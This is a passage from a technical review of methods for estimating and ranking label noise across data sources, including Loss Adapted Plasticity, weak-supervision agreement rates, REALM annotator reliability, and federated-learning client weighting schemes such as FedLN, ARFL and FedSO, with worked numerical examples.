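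Goswami and colleagues distinguish estimating the noise rate from detecting errors. They chose detection as the more general problem, since a list of the errors would also give their number, but an imperfect detector can flag far too many or too few examples. Their benchmark, AQuA, compares four detection methods on images, text, tables and time series, with 2%, 10% or 40% of the labels corrupted. SimiFeat, which compares each label with those of the most similar examples, did best, and confident learning did worst. Removing the labels that confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, without any added noise, reduced a later classifier's score from 74.3 to 46.0, probably because many of the discarded labels were correct.

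AQuA scores detection with an F1 score that weights wrong and correct labels by how common they are. A method that flagged nothing would average 75.8 over the three noise rates. One of the four methods, AUM, ranks examples by their average margin during training. It scored between 75.0 and 76.0 on 15 of the 16 datasets with uniform noise, so it probably flagged almost nothing, which amounts to estimating a noise rate of about zero. It still ranked above confident learning.

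## Comparing several sources in one training run

Many large datasets combine material from several hospitals, devices or annotators, and some of these sources make far more errors than others. Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2022), in *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability*, illustrate why it helps to know where each data point came from. In their illustration, a dataset has ten sources of equal size. Nine are clean, and half of the data from the tenth is bad. A data point drawn at random from the whole dataset is bad with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability is 0.5 if the data point came from the tenth source and zero if it came from any other.

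The probability that a mismatch between prediction and label indicates a wrong label also depends on the source. Suppose the bad data are wrong labels, and early in training the network's predictions differ from all the wrong labels and from 10% of the correct ones. If the source is unknown, a mismatch indicates a wrong label with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095) = 0.34. For the tenth source the probability is 0.91, and for the other nine it is zero. Nobody knows these noise rates in advance, but training accuracy would show the difference between the sources, since it would be 0.45 for the tenth and 0.90 for each of the others.

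Knowing which source each example came from can help even when an adversary corrupts some of the data. If an adversary controls a fixed fraction of the examples in a single dataset, no learning method can approach the best possible error, however much data there is. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that if the adversary instead controls whole sources, but fewer than half of them, a method that keeps the sources separate can approach the best possible error as each source grows. Merging the sources and applying a robust training method can't achieve this, and adding more sources of the same size doesn't necessarily help. The proof assumes that all the clean sources draw their examples from the same distribution, so large clean sources look very similar. A corrupted source therefore either stands out or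 resembles them too closely to do much harm.

### Loss Adapted Plasticity

The method that Capstick and colleagues propose, Loss Adapted Plasticity (LAP), trains one network on all the sources and gradually reduces the influence of those with unusually high loss. It relies on wrong labels having a higher loss than correct ones early in training. LAP keeps a counter *C* for each source, which starts at zero. At each training step, it does the following for every source in the batch:

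1. Record the average loss on the source's examples, and keep the last 25 of these values.
2. Take the mean of the 25 values.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the recent losses of all the other sources, giving less weight to sources that already have a high *C*.
4. Add 1 to *C* if the source's mean is more than λ standard deviations above the mean of the others. Otherwise subtract 1, but never go below zero.
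5. Multiply the source's contribution to the gradient by a weight that depends on *C*.

The weight is

$$w = 1 - \tanh^2(0.005\,\delta\,C)$$

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and δ sets how quickly a source loses influence. With δ = 1, the weight is 0.99 at *C* = 20, 0.79 at *C* = 100, 0.42 at *C* = 200 and 0.18 at *C* = 300. The curve is nearly flat at first, so a few unlucky batches hardly matter. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images fill 391 batches of 128, so a source that exceeded the threshold at every step would lose most of its influence within the first epoch.

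Most of the experiments used λ = 0.8. If the losses of equally good sources vary from step to step according to a normal distribution, a clean source exceeds this threshold on about 21% of steps. Its counter *C* falls on the other 79% and keeps returning to zero. *C* builds up only when a source exceeds the threshold on more than half of the steps, which can also happen to a clean source whose images are harder than the rest.

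The weighting in step 3 keeps a very noisy source from masking a moderately noisy one. Capstick and colleagues tested LAP on artificial data from five sources, with noise rates of 0, 2.5%, 5%, 25% and 100%. If, for example, their average losses were 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.70 and 2.20, and λ were 1, the source with 25% noise would be compared with four others whose unweighted mean is 0.74 and standard deviation is 0.85. Its loss of 0.70 would be well below the resulting threshold of 1.58. Once the worst source's weight was near zero, the threshold would drop to 0.29, and the source with 25% noise would be far above it. In the actual test, the sources lost influence in the order of their noise rates, although the method missed some noisy sources when λ was large.

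*C* counts how often a source is above the threshold, not how far above, so it does not estimate *r*. Sources with 30% and 100% wrong labels can both gain one point per step. The order in which the weights fall ranks the sources, but this ranking disappears once all the noisy sources have a weight near zero.

Using loss instead of accuracy can also change the ranking. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on every photograph from one source and divides the rest equally among nine other classes. The loss is 0.11 on a correct label and 4.50 on a wrong one, so if 10% of the labels are wrong, the average loss is 0.54 and *A* is 0.9. Suppose a second source has correct labels but blurry photographs, and the network gives the true class a probability of only 0.4, which is still the highest. The average loss is then 0.92, but *A* is 1. The blurry source ranks as worse by loss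 even though all its labels are correct. Accuracy is therefore the better choice for comparing label quality alone, but loss suits LAP, which is meant to deal with poor inputs as well as wrong labels.

### Tests on corrupted sources

Capstick and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 at random into ten sources and replaced all the labels in four of them with random ones. A small convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 62.7% with LAP and 57.5% with standard training. It reached 54.4% with co-teaching, Han and colleagues' method, which selects low-loss examples without using their source. With all the original labels, LAP and standard training both reached about 68%. Each batch in this comparison came from a single source. With mixed batches, accuracies were higher, but LAP's lead over standard training was similar (66.5% against 60.9%).

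Fully corrupted sources are easy to handle because their loss differs most from that of clean sources, and ignoring them discards almost no useful labels. A harder test added LAP to RRL, an existing method for training on noisy data, and varied the number of corrupted sources and the share of each source that was corrupted. The table shows the percentage gain in test accuracy from adding LAP.

| Corrupted sources, out of ten | 25% corrupted | 50% | 75% | 100% |
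|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.61 | 2.95 | 3.16 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 5.24 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 3.74 | 11.61 |

When four or six sources have 25% noise, the gain is much smaller than the variation between runs. Three quarters of the data in each of these sources is good, and Capstick and colleagues suspect that LAP reduced the sources' influence too early. They used the same λ throughout, and a higher value might have helped.

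They also tested human labelling errors, using the set of Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 labels in which about 40% are wrong. They gave these labels to between one and seven of the ten sources, for 25% to 100% of those sources' images. If the images were chosen at random, the affected sources had noise rates of only about 10% to 40%. LAP improved test accuracy at every level, but accuracy fell faster as the number of noisy sources rose than it did in a similar test with artificial errors on heart recordings labelled by 12 nurses.

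Much of LAP's benefit comes late in training. On ImageNet, with three of ten sources given wrong labels and two given distorted images, LAP raised the best top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the network's five most probable) from 68.1% to 70.6%. Averaged over the last ten epochs, accuracy was 66.3% with LAP and 43.0% without it. Someone who knew exactly when to stop training would therefore gain little from LAP on this dataset.

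When Capstick and colleagues treated every CIFAR-10 image as its own source, LAP reached 66.5% with random labels, the same as when the images were grouped into ten sources. This casts some doubt on how much the grouping contributed. The result is puzzling because each image appears only once per epoch. If *C* changes only when the image appears, it can reach at most 25 in 25 epochs, which leaves the weight above 0.98.

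Knowing an example's source doesn't help when every source has the same noise rate. On film reviews with their original labels, Co-teaching reached 85.1% and LAP 83.2%. Capstick and colleagues think the reviews contain some human labeling errors, and that dividing the reviews into sources at random spread these errors evenly.

### One shared network or one for each source

LAP evaluates each source using a network trained on all of them. The alternative is to train a separate network on each source and compare the training accuracies. Three photo archives, each with 100 photographs from each of ten classes, illustrate the difference. The table gives 1 − *A* for each archive, assuming that a network learns every regular pattern and memorizes nothing.

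| Wrong labels | True *r* | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scattered errors in archive 3 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.1 |
| Archive 3 labels all cats "dog" | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Archives 2 and 3 label all cats "dog" | 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| All three label all cats "dog" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When cats are labeled "dog" only in archive 3, the shared network learns the correct label from the other two archives and reveals the error, which a network trained on archive 3 alone would miss. But if archives 2 and 3 both contain this error, the shared network learns the wrong label, and archive 1 appears to be the worst although it is the only correct one. LAP would then reduce archive 1's influence because its loss is highest, so the network would learn even less from its correct cat labels.

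A majority of bad sources can mislead the comparison only if they make similar errors. In one test by Capstick and colleagues, six of ten sources of clothing pictures had random labels, which don't favour any particular wrong class. LAP reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for standard training, though both figures varied by several points between runs. The theorem of Konstantinov and colleagues assumes that most sources are clean because its adversary can coordinate the corrupted ones.

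Training a shared network can also fail to reveal an error that occurs in only one source, if that source is easy to recognize. Suppose the cats in archive 3 are labeled "dog" and every photograph in that archive has a date stamp in the corner. The network can then learn to label cats with a date stamp "dog" and other cats "cat", and the archive's training accuracy rises to 1 despite the wrong labels.

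For scattered errors, the advantage of a shared network is that all the sources are measured at the same moment with the same weights, whereas separate networks may start to memorize at different times. But a bad source can't affect the results of the others if each has its own network.

If the sources label the same items, their accuracy can be estimated without training a classifier at all. Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, do this from the rates at which sources agree and disagree. The simplest case has two classes and three sources with independent errors. Let *e<sub>i</sub>* be the accuracy of source *i* minus its error rate, and let *c<sub>ij</sub>* be the rate at which sources *i* and *j* agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Then *c<sub>ij</sub>* = *e<sub>i</sub>e<sub>j</sub>*, and

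$$e_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

For accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the three values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *e*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8 or −0.8. The agreement rates would be the same if the sources were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so here too someone has to assume that the sources are mostly right. The general method also requires knowing which sources have related errors, such as two that copy from the same database. In many merged datasets each example has only one label, so there is no agreement to measure. A shared network makes up for this by predicting what the other sources would have recorded for a similar image.

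### Weak label sources in remote sensing

A small set of verified labels can show how reliable each source is. In *A Novel Technique for Robust Training of Deep Networks*, Perantoni and Bruzzone (2025) use such a set to train on satellite images whose labels come from several unreliable sources, such as outdated maps. They first train a classifier on the verified images, then compare its predictions with each source's labels to estimate a separate transition matrix *T*<sup>(*s*)</sup> for each source *s*.

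The final network trains on all the data, but its loss takes each source's habits into account. If *u<sub>j</sub>* is the network's probability for true class *j*, the predicted probability that source *s* has recorded label *k* is

$$\tilde{u}_k = \sum_j T^{(s)}_{jk}\,u_j$$

and the loss is calculated from this value. Suppose an old map still says "forest" for 40% of the areas that are now residential. The network gives an image a probability of 0.95 for residential and 0.05 for forest, and the map says "forest". If the map labels all real forests correctly, the predicted probability of its label is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.05 = 0.43, so the loss is 0.84. With the same label from a source that never makes this mistake, the loss would be 3.00 and would push the network much harder towards "forest".

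Perantoni and Bruzzone tested this on EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes of land use. About 1,080 images kept their verified labels. Three weak sources, each three times as large as the verified set, had artificial errors. The errors were spread evenly over the classes in one source, imitated changes in land use in another, and were confusions between similar classes in the third. A network trained on the verified images alone had a test accuracy of 88.0%.

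| Noise rate of each weak source | Ordinary training | One matrix per source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| 0.3 | 91.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 94.0% |

They also compared this method with estimating one matrix for the merged data, using a single weak source nine times the size of the verified set. At *r* = 0.1, the two methods performed equally well. At *r* = 0.5, test accuracy was 94.6% when the verified and weak labels were kept apart, 89.3% with one matrix for all the data, and 63.6% with ordinary training. In this test, once *r* reached 0.4, a wrong label outnumbered the true one for some classes, and ordinary training did worse with the weak labels than without them.

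The matrices don't have to be accurate for the final accuracy to be high. In a test with *r* = 0.4, matrices from a classifier that was 65% accurate led to a final accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 94.4% for matrices from one that was 90% accurate. The good results are therefore weak evidence that the matrices measure noise rates well, especially because the classifier's own mistakes count as wrong labels.

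### How well sources are ranked

Few experiments directly test whether training accuracy or loss on each source correctly ranks the sources by their known noise rates. Most report the final network's test accuracy, which can improve even if the ranking is only roughly correct. *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026) does score rankings, but it ranks individual satellite images rather than sources.

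The most direct test of training accuracy uses a separate network for each label set. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on several label sets for CIFAR-10, including three sets of human labels from Wei and colleagues. They measured 1 − *A* on 5,000 training images. The last column shows a different estimate, the share of labels their own method flagged. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

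| Label set | True *r* | 1 − *A*, epoch 2 | 1 − *A*, epoch 40 | Flagged, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Human, majority vote | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Human, one worker | 16.5 | 17.7 | 0.1 | 11.8 |
| Symmetric noise | 20.3 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 19.4 |
| Human, worst label | 39.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 | 28.9 |
| Symmetric noise | 58.4 | 61.0 | 1.9 | 54.8 |

After two epochs, 1 − *A* ranks all six sets correctly and is within 2.6 points of the true noise rate for each, even for human errors. By epoch 40 the two cleanest sets are tied, and a difference of 0.1 points between the others amounts to five images.

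These conditions are favourable because all six sets label the same images and so are equally difficult. After two epochs, the estimate for CIFAR-100 with its original labels was 8.8%, almost the same as the estimate for the CIFAR-10 set with 8.3% of its labels wrong.

The last column comes from the label-swap audit, which uses how an example's gradient is distributed over the network's weights. Fitting a wrong label shrinks the gradient but doesn't erase this pattern. The audit compares the pattern with the average pattern of each class, relabels the example as the most similar other class, and flags it if the new label fits better. At epoch 40 it still ranked the six sets correctly. But it misses more errors between similar classes, so its estimate was 96% of the true rate for 20.3% symmetric noise and only about 73% for the worst human labels. If it also found 73% of the true rate in a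 source with 25% human errors, it would estimate about 18%, and that source would appear cleaner than the one with 20.3% symmetric noise.

For a shared network, the closest test comes from Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, who train a language model on answers from several annotators and learn a reliability β for each one at the same time. They assume that annotator *i* gives answer *y* with probability

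$$\beta_i\,P(y) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

where *P*(*y*) is the model's own probability for the answer and *K* is the number of options. An annotator's β rises when the model gives their answers a probability above 1/*K*, and falls when it gives them less.

In the main simulations, only one of three annotators answered each question. The learned order matched the true order on all five datasets and for all three combinations of annotators. With ten annotators whose accuracies were evenly spaced, the rank correlation was between 0.82 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

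Ghiasvand and colleagues warn against reading a low β as an annotator's accuracy. The two differ partly because, under the formula, an annotator with β = 0 still guesses correctly one time in *K*. The implied noise rate is therefore (1 − β)(*K* − 1)/*K*. The next table applies this conversion to three annotators with true noise rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Dataset | *K* | Epochs of training | True *r* = 0.1 | True *r* = 0.5 | True *r* = 0.9 |
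|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 2.9 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 3.6 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| ARC | 4 | 9.5 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 28 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On OpenBookQA and RiddleSense, the estimated noise rates for the two better annotators are close to the true rates. The formula always underestimates the worst annotator's noise rate because it can't give a value above (*K* − 1)/*K*, the error rate of random guessing. On ARC and PubMedQA, which had the longest training, the estimate for the annotator who was wrong half the time is much too low. Memorization would have this effect, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

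In one simulation on PIQA, which has two options per question, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time, so 63% of the labels were wrong. The largest model reached a test accuracy of 26.3% with ordinary training, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and 76.5% with REALM. The training objective doesn't explain this success, because the average loss would be lower if the model learned the wrong answers and treated the good annotator as the one who guesses (0.45, compared with 0.57 for learning the right answers).

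The language model's predictions were probably accurate enough at the start for training to favour the annotator whose labels matched them. Tests on a smaller model support this explanation. When β could change only slowly, the model learned the wrong answers first, and accuracy dropped from about 66% to about 40%. Accuracy also fell, to 43.6%, with nine poor annotators and one good one. A network that starts with random weights has no such advantage and would have to fit the majority's labels.

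## Judging clients in federated learning

In federated learning, the sources never merge their data. Each participant, called a client, might be a hospital, a company or a phone. A central server sends the current network to some of the clients, each client trains it on its own data for a few epochs, and the server averages the weights of the networks that come back. One such exchange is a round. In the standard procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg), a client with *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* examples counts in proportion to its size:

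$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

The server receives model weights from the clients, but no images or labels. Tam, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Federated Noisy Client Learning* that the server therefore can't remove suspicious examples, and that no single noise matrix describes clients with different error patterns. The server can still give each client a weight, as Loss Adapted Plasticity does for pooled sources, but it has to base that weight on what the clients send.

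The memorization effect suggests that clients should send their training accuracy under the averaged model. Before training each round, a client can apply this model to its own examples and compare the predictions with the observed labels. The fraction that match is its training accuracy *A*, and 1 − *A* estimates its noise rate if the model is still in its early-learning phase. Like other shared networks, the averaged model can also reveal a regular error that only one client makes. In practice, most methods use a related quantity instead of accuracy, such as confidence or loss.

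### Confidence after one early round

Tsouvalas, Saeed and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony*, propose FedLN, a group of three methods for clients with different amounts of computing power. The cheapest estimates each client's noise rate once, at round 30 of 200. It uses the energy score

$$s = \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

where *z<sub>j</sub>* is the network's raw output for class *j*, before conversion to a probability. The score is high when at least one output is high. The estimate takes four steps:

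1. Score every example with the averaged model, and set a threshold at the 75th percentile of these scores.
2. Let each client train as usual, then score its examples again with its own updated model.
3. Take the share of a client's new scores that are below the threshold as its estimated noise rate.
4. In all later rounds, multiply the client's usual weight by one minus this estimate.

The scores measure confidence and don't depend directly on the labels. The method relies on clients with good labels producing confident models sooner. On CIFAR-10, the scores of clients with and without wrong labels formed clearly separate groups at round 30.

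The estimate isn't on the same scale as *r*. If local training left the scores unchanged, 75% of them would be below the threshold, so the average estimate would be 0.75 even with perfect labels. Tsouvalas and colleagues accept that the estimate may be imprecise and use it only to set weights. The score is also weak at finding individual wrong labels. When 24 of the 30 clients had label errors, its AUC was 0.69 with 40% of those clients' labels wrong and 0.58 with 70% wrong. Test accuracy with the weighting was 69.5% and 65.3% at these noise rates, compared with 68.8% and 57.7% for FedAvg. With no wrong labels, the weighting reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 76.4%.

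The method also needs some clients with nearly perfect labels. When the six clean clients in the 40% test had 4% wrong labels instead of none, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points across four error patterns. This change added less than one percentage point to the overall noise rate, and the six clients' labels were still far more accurate than the rest. Tsouvalas and colleagues explain that the separation between the two groups' scores depends on how quickly the clean clients' models generalize.

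Another FedLN method makes its estimate before training begins. It compares each label with the most common label among the 100 most similar images at the same client, using a pretrained network to measure similarity. Its AUC was 0.94 and 0.92 at the two noise rates when errors were evenly spread, but 0.62 when 70% of the labels were wrong and the errors were concentrated on fewer classes. In that case, the wrong label was often the most common one among similar images.

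### Loss and gradient norms

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2021), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, weight clients by loss. In their method, ARFL, each selected client measures the averaged model's loss on its training data before local training, and sends the result along with its updated model. The server then calculates the weight

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_p}\left[1 + \frac{n_p\,(\bar{L}_p - L_k)}{\lambda}\right]_+$$

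Here *L<sub>k</sub>* is the client's loss, *L̄<sub>p</sub>* is the average loss of the *p* clients with the lowest losses, *n<sub>p</sub>* is the number of examples those clients hold, and λ sets how much extra loss the server tolerates. The brackets turn negative values into zero, and *p* is the largest number for which all *p* clients have nonzero weights.

Suppose ten clients have datasets of the same size and λ equals the total number of examples. Seven clients report a loss of 0.5, one reports 1.2 and two report 2.5. The weights are 0.134 for each of the seven, 0.064 for the eighth and zero for the last two. Unlike the counter in Loss Adapted Plasticity, the weight depends on how far a client's loss is above the average.

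ARFL worked well with badly corrupted clients. After Li, Ngai and colleagues shuffled the labels of 30 of 100 CIFAR-10 clients, test accuracy was 71.7% with ARFL and 61.2% with FedAvg. With 50 shuffled clients, the figures were 69.7% and 47.0%. In another test, they gave every image at a corrupted client the same label. A network trained on that client alone could reach *A* = 1 by always predicting that label, but the averaged model has a high loss on that client's data. With half the clients corrupted this way, ARFL reached 70.3% and FedAvg 51.8%.

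ARFL had some advantage in these tests because λ was 10,000 times larger for clean data than for corrupted data. At the larger value, the weights are almost the same as in FedAvg, so ARFL's accuracy of 73.4% on clean data doesn't show how it would weight honest clients when nobody knows whether there are errors. ARFL also compares losses from different rounds. Only 20 of the 100 clients took part in each round, and the server kept the last reported loss for the others. A client that hasn't taken part recently can look worse simply because its loss was measured on an older, less accurate model.

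A server can compare clients' gradient norms even earlier, in the first round. *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (Li, Funk and colleagues, 2024) presents FedNS, in which each client records the gradient norm for every batch in that round. The server divides the clients into two clusters, treats the one with larger norms as clean, and reduces the influence of the other. It always forms two clusters, even if every client is clean.

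FedNS targets corrupted images, such as blurred or low-contrast ones, not wrong labels. The same rule might work for wrong labels at the very start of training, when opposing gradients within a batch partly cancel. Later, the relation between label noise and gradient size could reverse, because wrongly labelled examples keep large gradients after the network has fitted the correctly labelled ones.

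### No consistent warm-up period

Estimating label quality from an early round assumes that there is an early-learning phase. *FNBench*, a comparison of 18 methods by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), casts doubt on this. In an earlier federated study, where all the clients had the same noise rate and the same mix of classes, test accuracy followed the usual pattern of rising during a warm-up period and then declining as the network fit wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues reproduced this pattern on CIFAR-10 under those conditions, but they found no consistent warm-up period when clients had different noise rates, whether or not the class mixes were the same. They conclude that the memorization effect doesn't always hold in federated learning and can't by itself explain the damage wrong labels do there.

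This is a serious problem for comparing clients, since different noise rates are the reason for comparing them. However, the evidence consists of test accuracy curves, which don't show *a* and *M* separately. A network can fit correct labels first without a later decline in test accuracy. *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that the averaged model memorized at most 30% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10, far less than a network trained on pooled data. The averaged model's test accuracy also didn't show the usual decline.

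Without the peak, the most common signal for when to read *A* is still unavailable. FedLN's round 30 can't replace it, because Tsouvalas and colleagues chose that round by checking when the scores best separated labels they already knew to be right or wrong.

### Memorization before and after averaging

*M* has two values in each round, one for a client's own model after local training and one for the averaged model. *Revisiting Early-Learning Regularization* (Kim, Kim and Yun, 2024) calls these local and global memorization. The next table gives *a* and *M* at the end of the paper's CIFAR-10 runs with FedAvg. The last two columns are calculated from these values, assuming they are the same at every client.

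| Model | *a* | *M* | 1 − *A* at a client with *r* = 0 | 1 − *A* at a client with *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, even classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Averaged, even classes | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Local, uneven classes | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Averaged, uneven classes | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

When the classes were evenly distributed, the local models had memorized every wrong label, so their training accuracy contained no information about *r*. Kim and colleagues attribute this to each client having so little data. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are split evenly among 100 clients, each has 500, or about 50 per class. In the theory of feature learning, reducing the data to a hundredth also reduces the shared signal's advantage over private noise to a hundredth.

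Averaging the clients' models undoes part of the memorization. If ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in a round, a weight change that only one of them makes, to fit its own wrong labels, shrinks to a tenth, while a change that all of them make is kept in full. A client should therefore measure *A* with the averaged model it receives, before training on its own labels again, as ARFL does with loss.

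Even the averaged model can memorize a lot. It reached 72% in Kim and colleagues' even-class run, compared with the 30% limit that Tian and colleagues observed, so whether it memorizes slowly depends on the setting.

FedGR, a method by Tian and colleagues, uses the averaged model to find wrong labels at each client. In every round a client takes part in, it records the averaged model's loss on each of its examples. It sends each example's mean loss over those rounds to the server. The server fits one mixture model to the losses from all the clients and estimates each client's noise rate as the share of its examples in the high-loss group. Tian and colleagues consider this more reliable than letting each client separate its own examples, because a single client has too few.

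### Clients with different classes

An uneven mix of classes can look like label noise. Suppose the averaged model recognizes 95% of trucks but only 75% of cats, and has memorized nothing. A client with only cats and perfect labels has an estimated noise rate of 0.25. A client with only trucks and 15% wrong labels has an estimated noise rate of 0.19, so its labels appear cleaner than the first client's.

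The problem can get worse during training. A client that has only cats and dogs will produce a model that recognizes trucks poorly, and averaging many such models gives a poorer classifier. In the table above, *a* for the averaged model is 0.91 with even classes and 0.69 with uneven ones. The drop could also come from wrong labels, which affected 80% of the clients in the first run and all of them in the second. Whatever the cause, at *a* = 0.69 a perfectly labelled client would appear to have a noise rate of 0.31.

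*FNBench* includes FedNoRo, a method designed for this problem. FedNoRo describes each client by its average loss on each class, uses a mixture model to divide the clients into a clean and a noisy group, and trains the groups differently. The table gives F1 scores for classifying CIFAR-10 test images, with symmetric noise that increases steadily from the first client to the last.

| Class mix | FedAvg, *r* from 0 to 0.4 | FedNoRo, *r* from 0 to 0.4 | FedAvg, *r* from 0 to 0.8 | FedNoRo, *r* from 0 to 0.8 |
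|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 73.4 | 73.3 | 54.2 | 67.0 |
| More uneven | 62.7 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 57.3 |
| At most five classes per client | 60.1 | 57.0 | 38.7 | 41.5 |

FedNoRo's 13-point advantage at the higher noise rates drops to 3 points when each client has at most five classes, and at the lower rates FedNoRo does worse than FedAvg. One likely reason is that two clients with few classes in common have few losses to compare. Jiang and colleagues found no method that was best in every setting.

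### Labels scored by models that never trained on them

Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply held-out scoring to federated learning in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*. Chen and colleagues used held-out scoring on pooled data. In the federated method, called FedSO, every client splits its examples into two halves. The clients jointly train one model on the first halves and another on the second, and each model scores the labels in the halves it didn't train on.

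These scores alone are too suspicious of hard images, so each client also estimates its own class mix π<sub>*k*</sub> and transition matrix *T*<sup>(*k*)</sup>. If the held-out model gives class *c* a probability *q*(*c*) on an image, and *m*(*c*) is its average probability for that class, the probability that an image with observed label *j* really belongs to class *c* is

$$P(c \mid j) \;\propto\; \frac{q(c)}{m(c)}\;\pi_k(c)\;T^{(k)}_{cj}$$

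The value for *c* = *j* is the label's trust. Suppose an image has the label "cat", the model gives cat a probability of 0.3 and dog 0.7, all classes are equally common, and 40% of labels are wrong. If the client labels all its mislabelled dogs "cat", the trust is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39. If it spreads its errors evenly over nine classes, the trust is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.031) = 0.85. The final network trains on every original label, weighted by its trust.

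Peng and colleagues compared FedSO with 15 other methods, including FedNoRo and FedCorr, which also looks for clients with many wrong labels. They used 20 clients, and about 40% of the labels in each dataset were wrong. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, artificial errors | CIFAR-100, artificial errors | CIFAR-10, human errors | CIFAR-100, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 72.8% | 40.7% | 69.1% | 50.9% |
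| FedNoRo | 66.9% | 42.5% | 65.5% | 51.5% |
| FedCorr | 76.0% | 51.8% | 72.8% | 54.7% |
| FedSO | 87.8% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 61.4% |

Part of this gain comes from FedSO starting with a network pretrained on the clients' images without labels, and from its use of a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. With both of these but no trust weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.1%, so the weights added 5.7 points. The comparison also put methods that judge whole clients at a disadvantage, because every client had the same noise rate in the tests with artificial errors. The results show that judging individual labels helps, but they don't show whether FedSO can rank clients.

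FedSO can also estimate *r* by counting the labels with a trust below 0.5. The last column of the next table gives this estimate for CIFAR-10 with artificial errors, based on the error rates that Peng and colleagues report. The true noise rate is 0.40.

| How labels are scored | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels rejected | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the label | 26.2% | 14.5% | 0.38 |
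| The same, adjusted for the client's errors | 62.7% | 0.2% | 0.15 |
| Model not trained on the label | 2.8% | 44.3% | 0.65 |
| The same, adjusted for the client's errors (FedSO) | 7.3% | 8.8% | 0.42 |

The first estimate is close only because two large errors nearly cancel. FedSO's estimate is about as accurate, but the errors that go into it are much smaller. In the second row, the adjustment starts from memorized predictions. The model is confident about wrong labels it has trained on, and the adjustment usually makes those labels look even more reliable.

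Errors that many clients share remain hard to detect. Held-out models predicted 4.9% of the artificial wrong labels on CIFAR-10 but 13.0% of the human ones, because people at different clients confuse the same classes. FedSO also assumes that at least half of the labels in each class are correct at every client, so it would underestimate the share of wrong labels at a client that calls 60% of its dogs "cat".

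### What a dishonest client could do

All of these methods depend on clients to honestly report their measurements or apply their weights. Jiang and colleagues list free riders, who label carelessly because they have little reason to do better, and deliberate attackers among the sources of wrong labels. Both would benefit from a false report. In the ARFL example with ten clients, suppose one of the two with a loss of 2.5 reports a loss of zero. Its weight rises from zero to 0.163, while each of the seven best clients gets only 0.113. Li, Ngai and colleagues assume that corrupted clients have higher losses and don't cooperate with one another, but the server cannot check the losses it receives. False energy scores or gradient norms would distort the results of FedLN or FedNS in the same way.

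A client can replace all its labels with the averaged model's predictions, which raises *A* to exactly 1 without any misreporting. The client then contributes nothing new, and if its original labels were correct, it has replaced some of them with the model's mistakes.

If the server has verified examples of its own, it can test each client's model on them instead of relying on the numbers clients report. It can also measure how far each client's model is from the averaged one, which needs only the weights it already receives. Fed-NCL, the method of Tam and colleagues, combines this distance with an estimate of data quality. But an honest client with unusual classes also sends back a model far from the average, and an attacker who changes only a few labels may send back one close to it.

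## Fine-tuning language models on noisy labels

Most evidence on the memorization effect comes from image networks that start with random weights. Language models are usually pretrained first on predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains them further on a smaller dataset for one task, such as sorting reviews or solving maths problems. A pretrained model may already answer many of the examples correctly before fine-tuning, fine-tuning often lasts only two or three epochs, and the answers may be free text instead of a choice between fixed classes. Each of these differences affects what 1 − *A* measures.

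### What changes after pretraining

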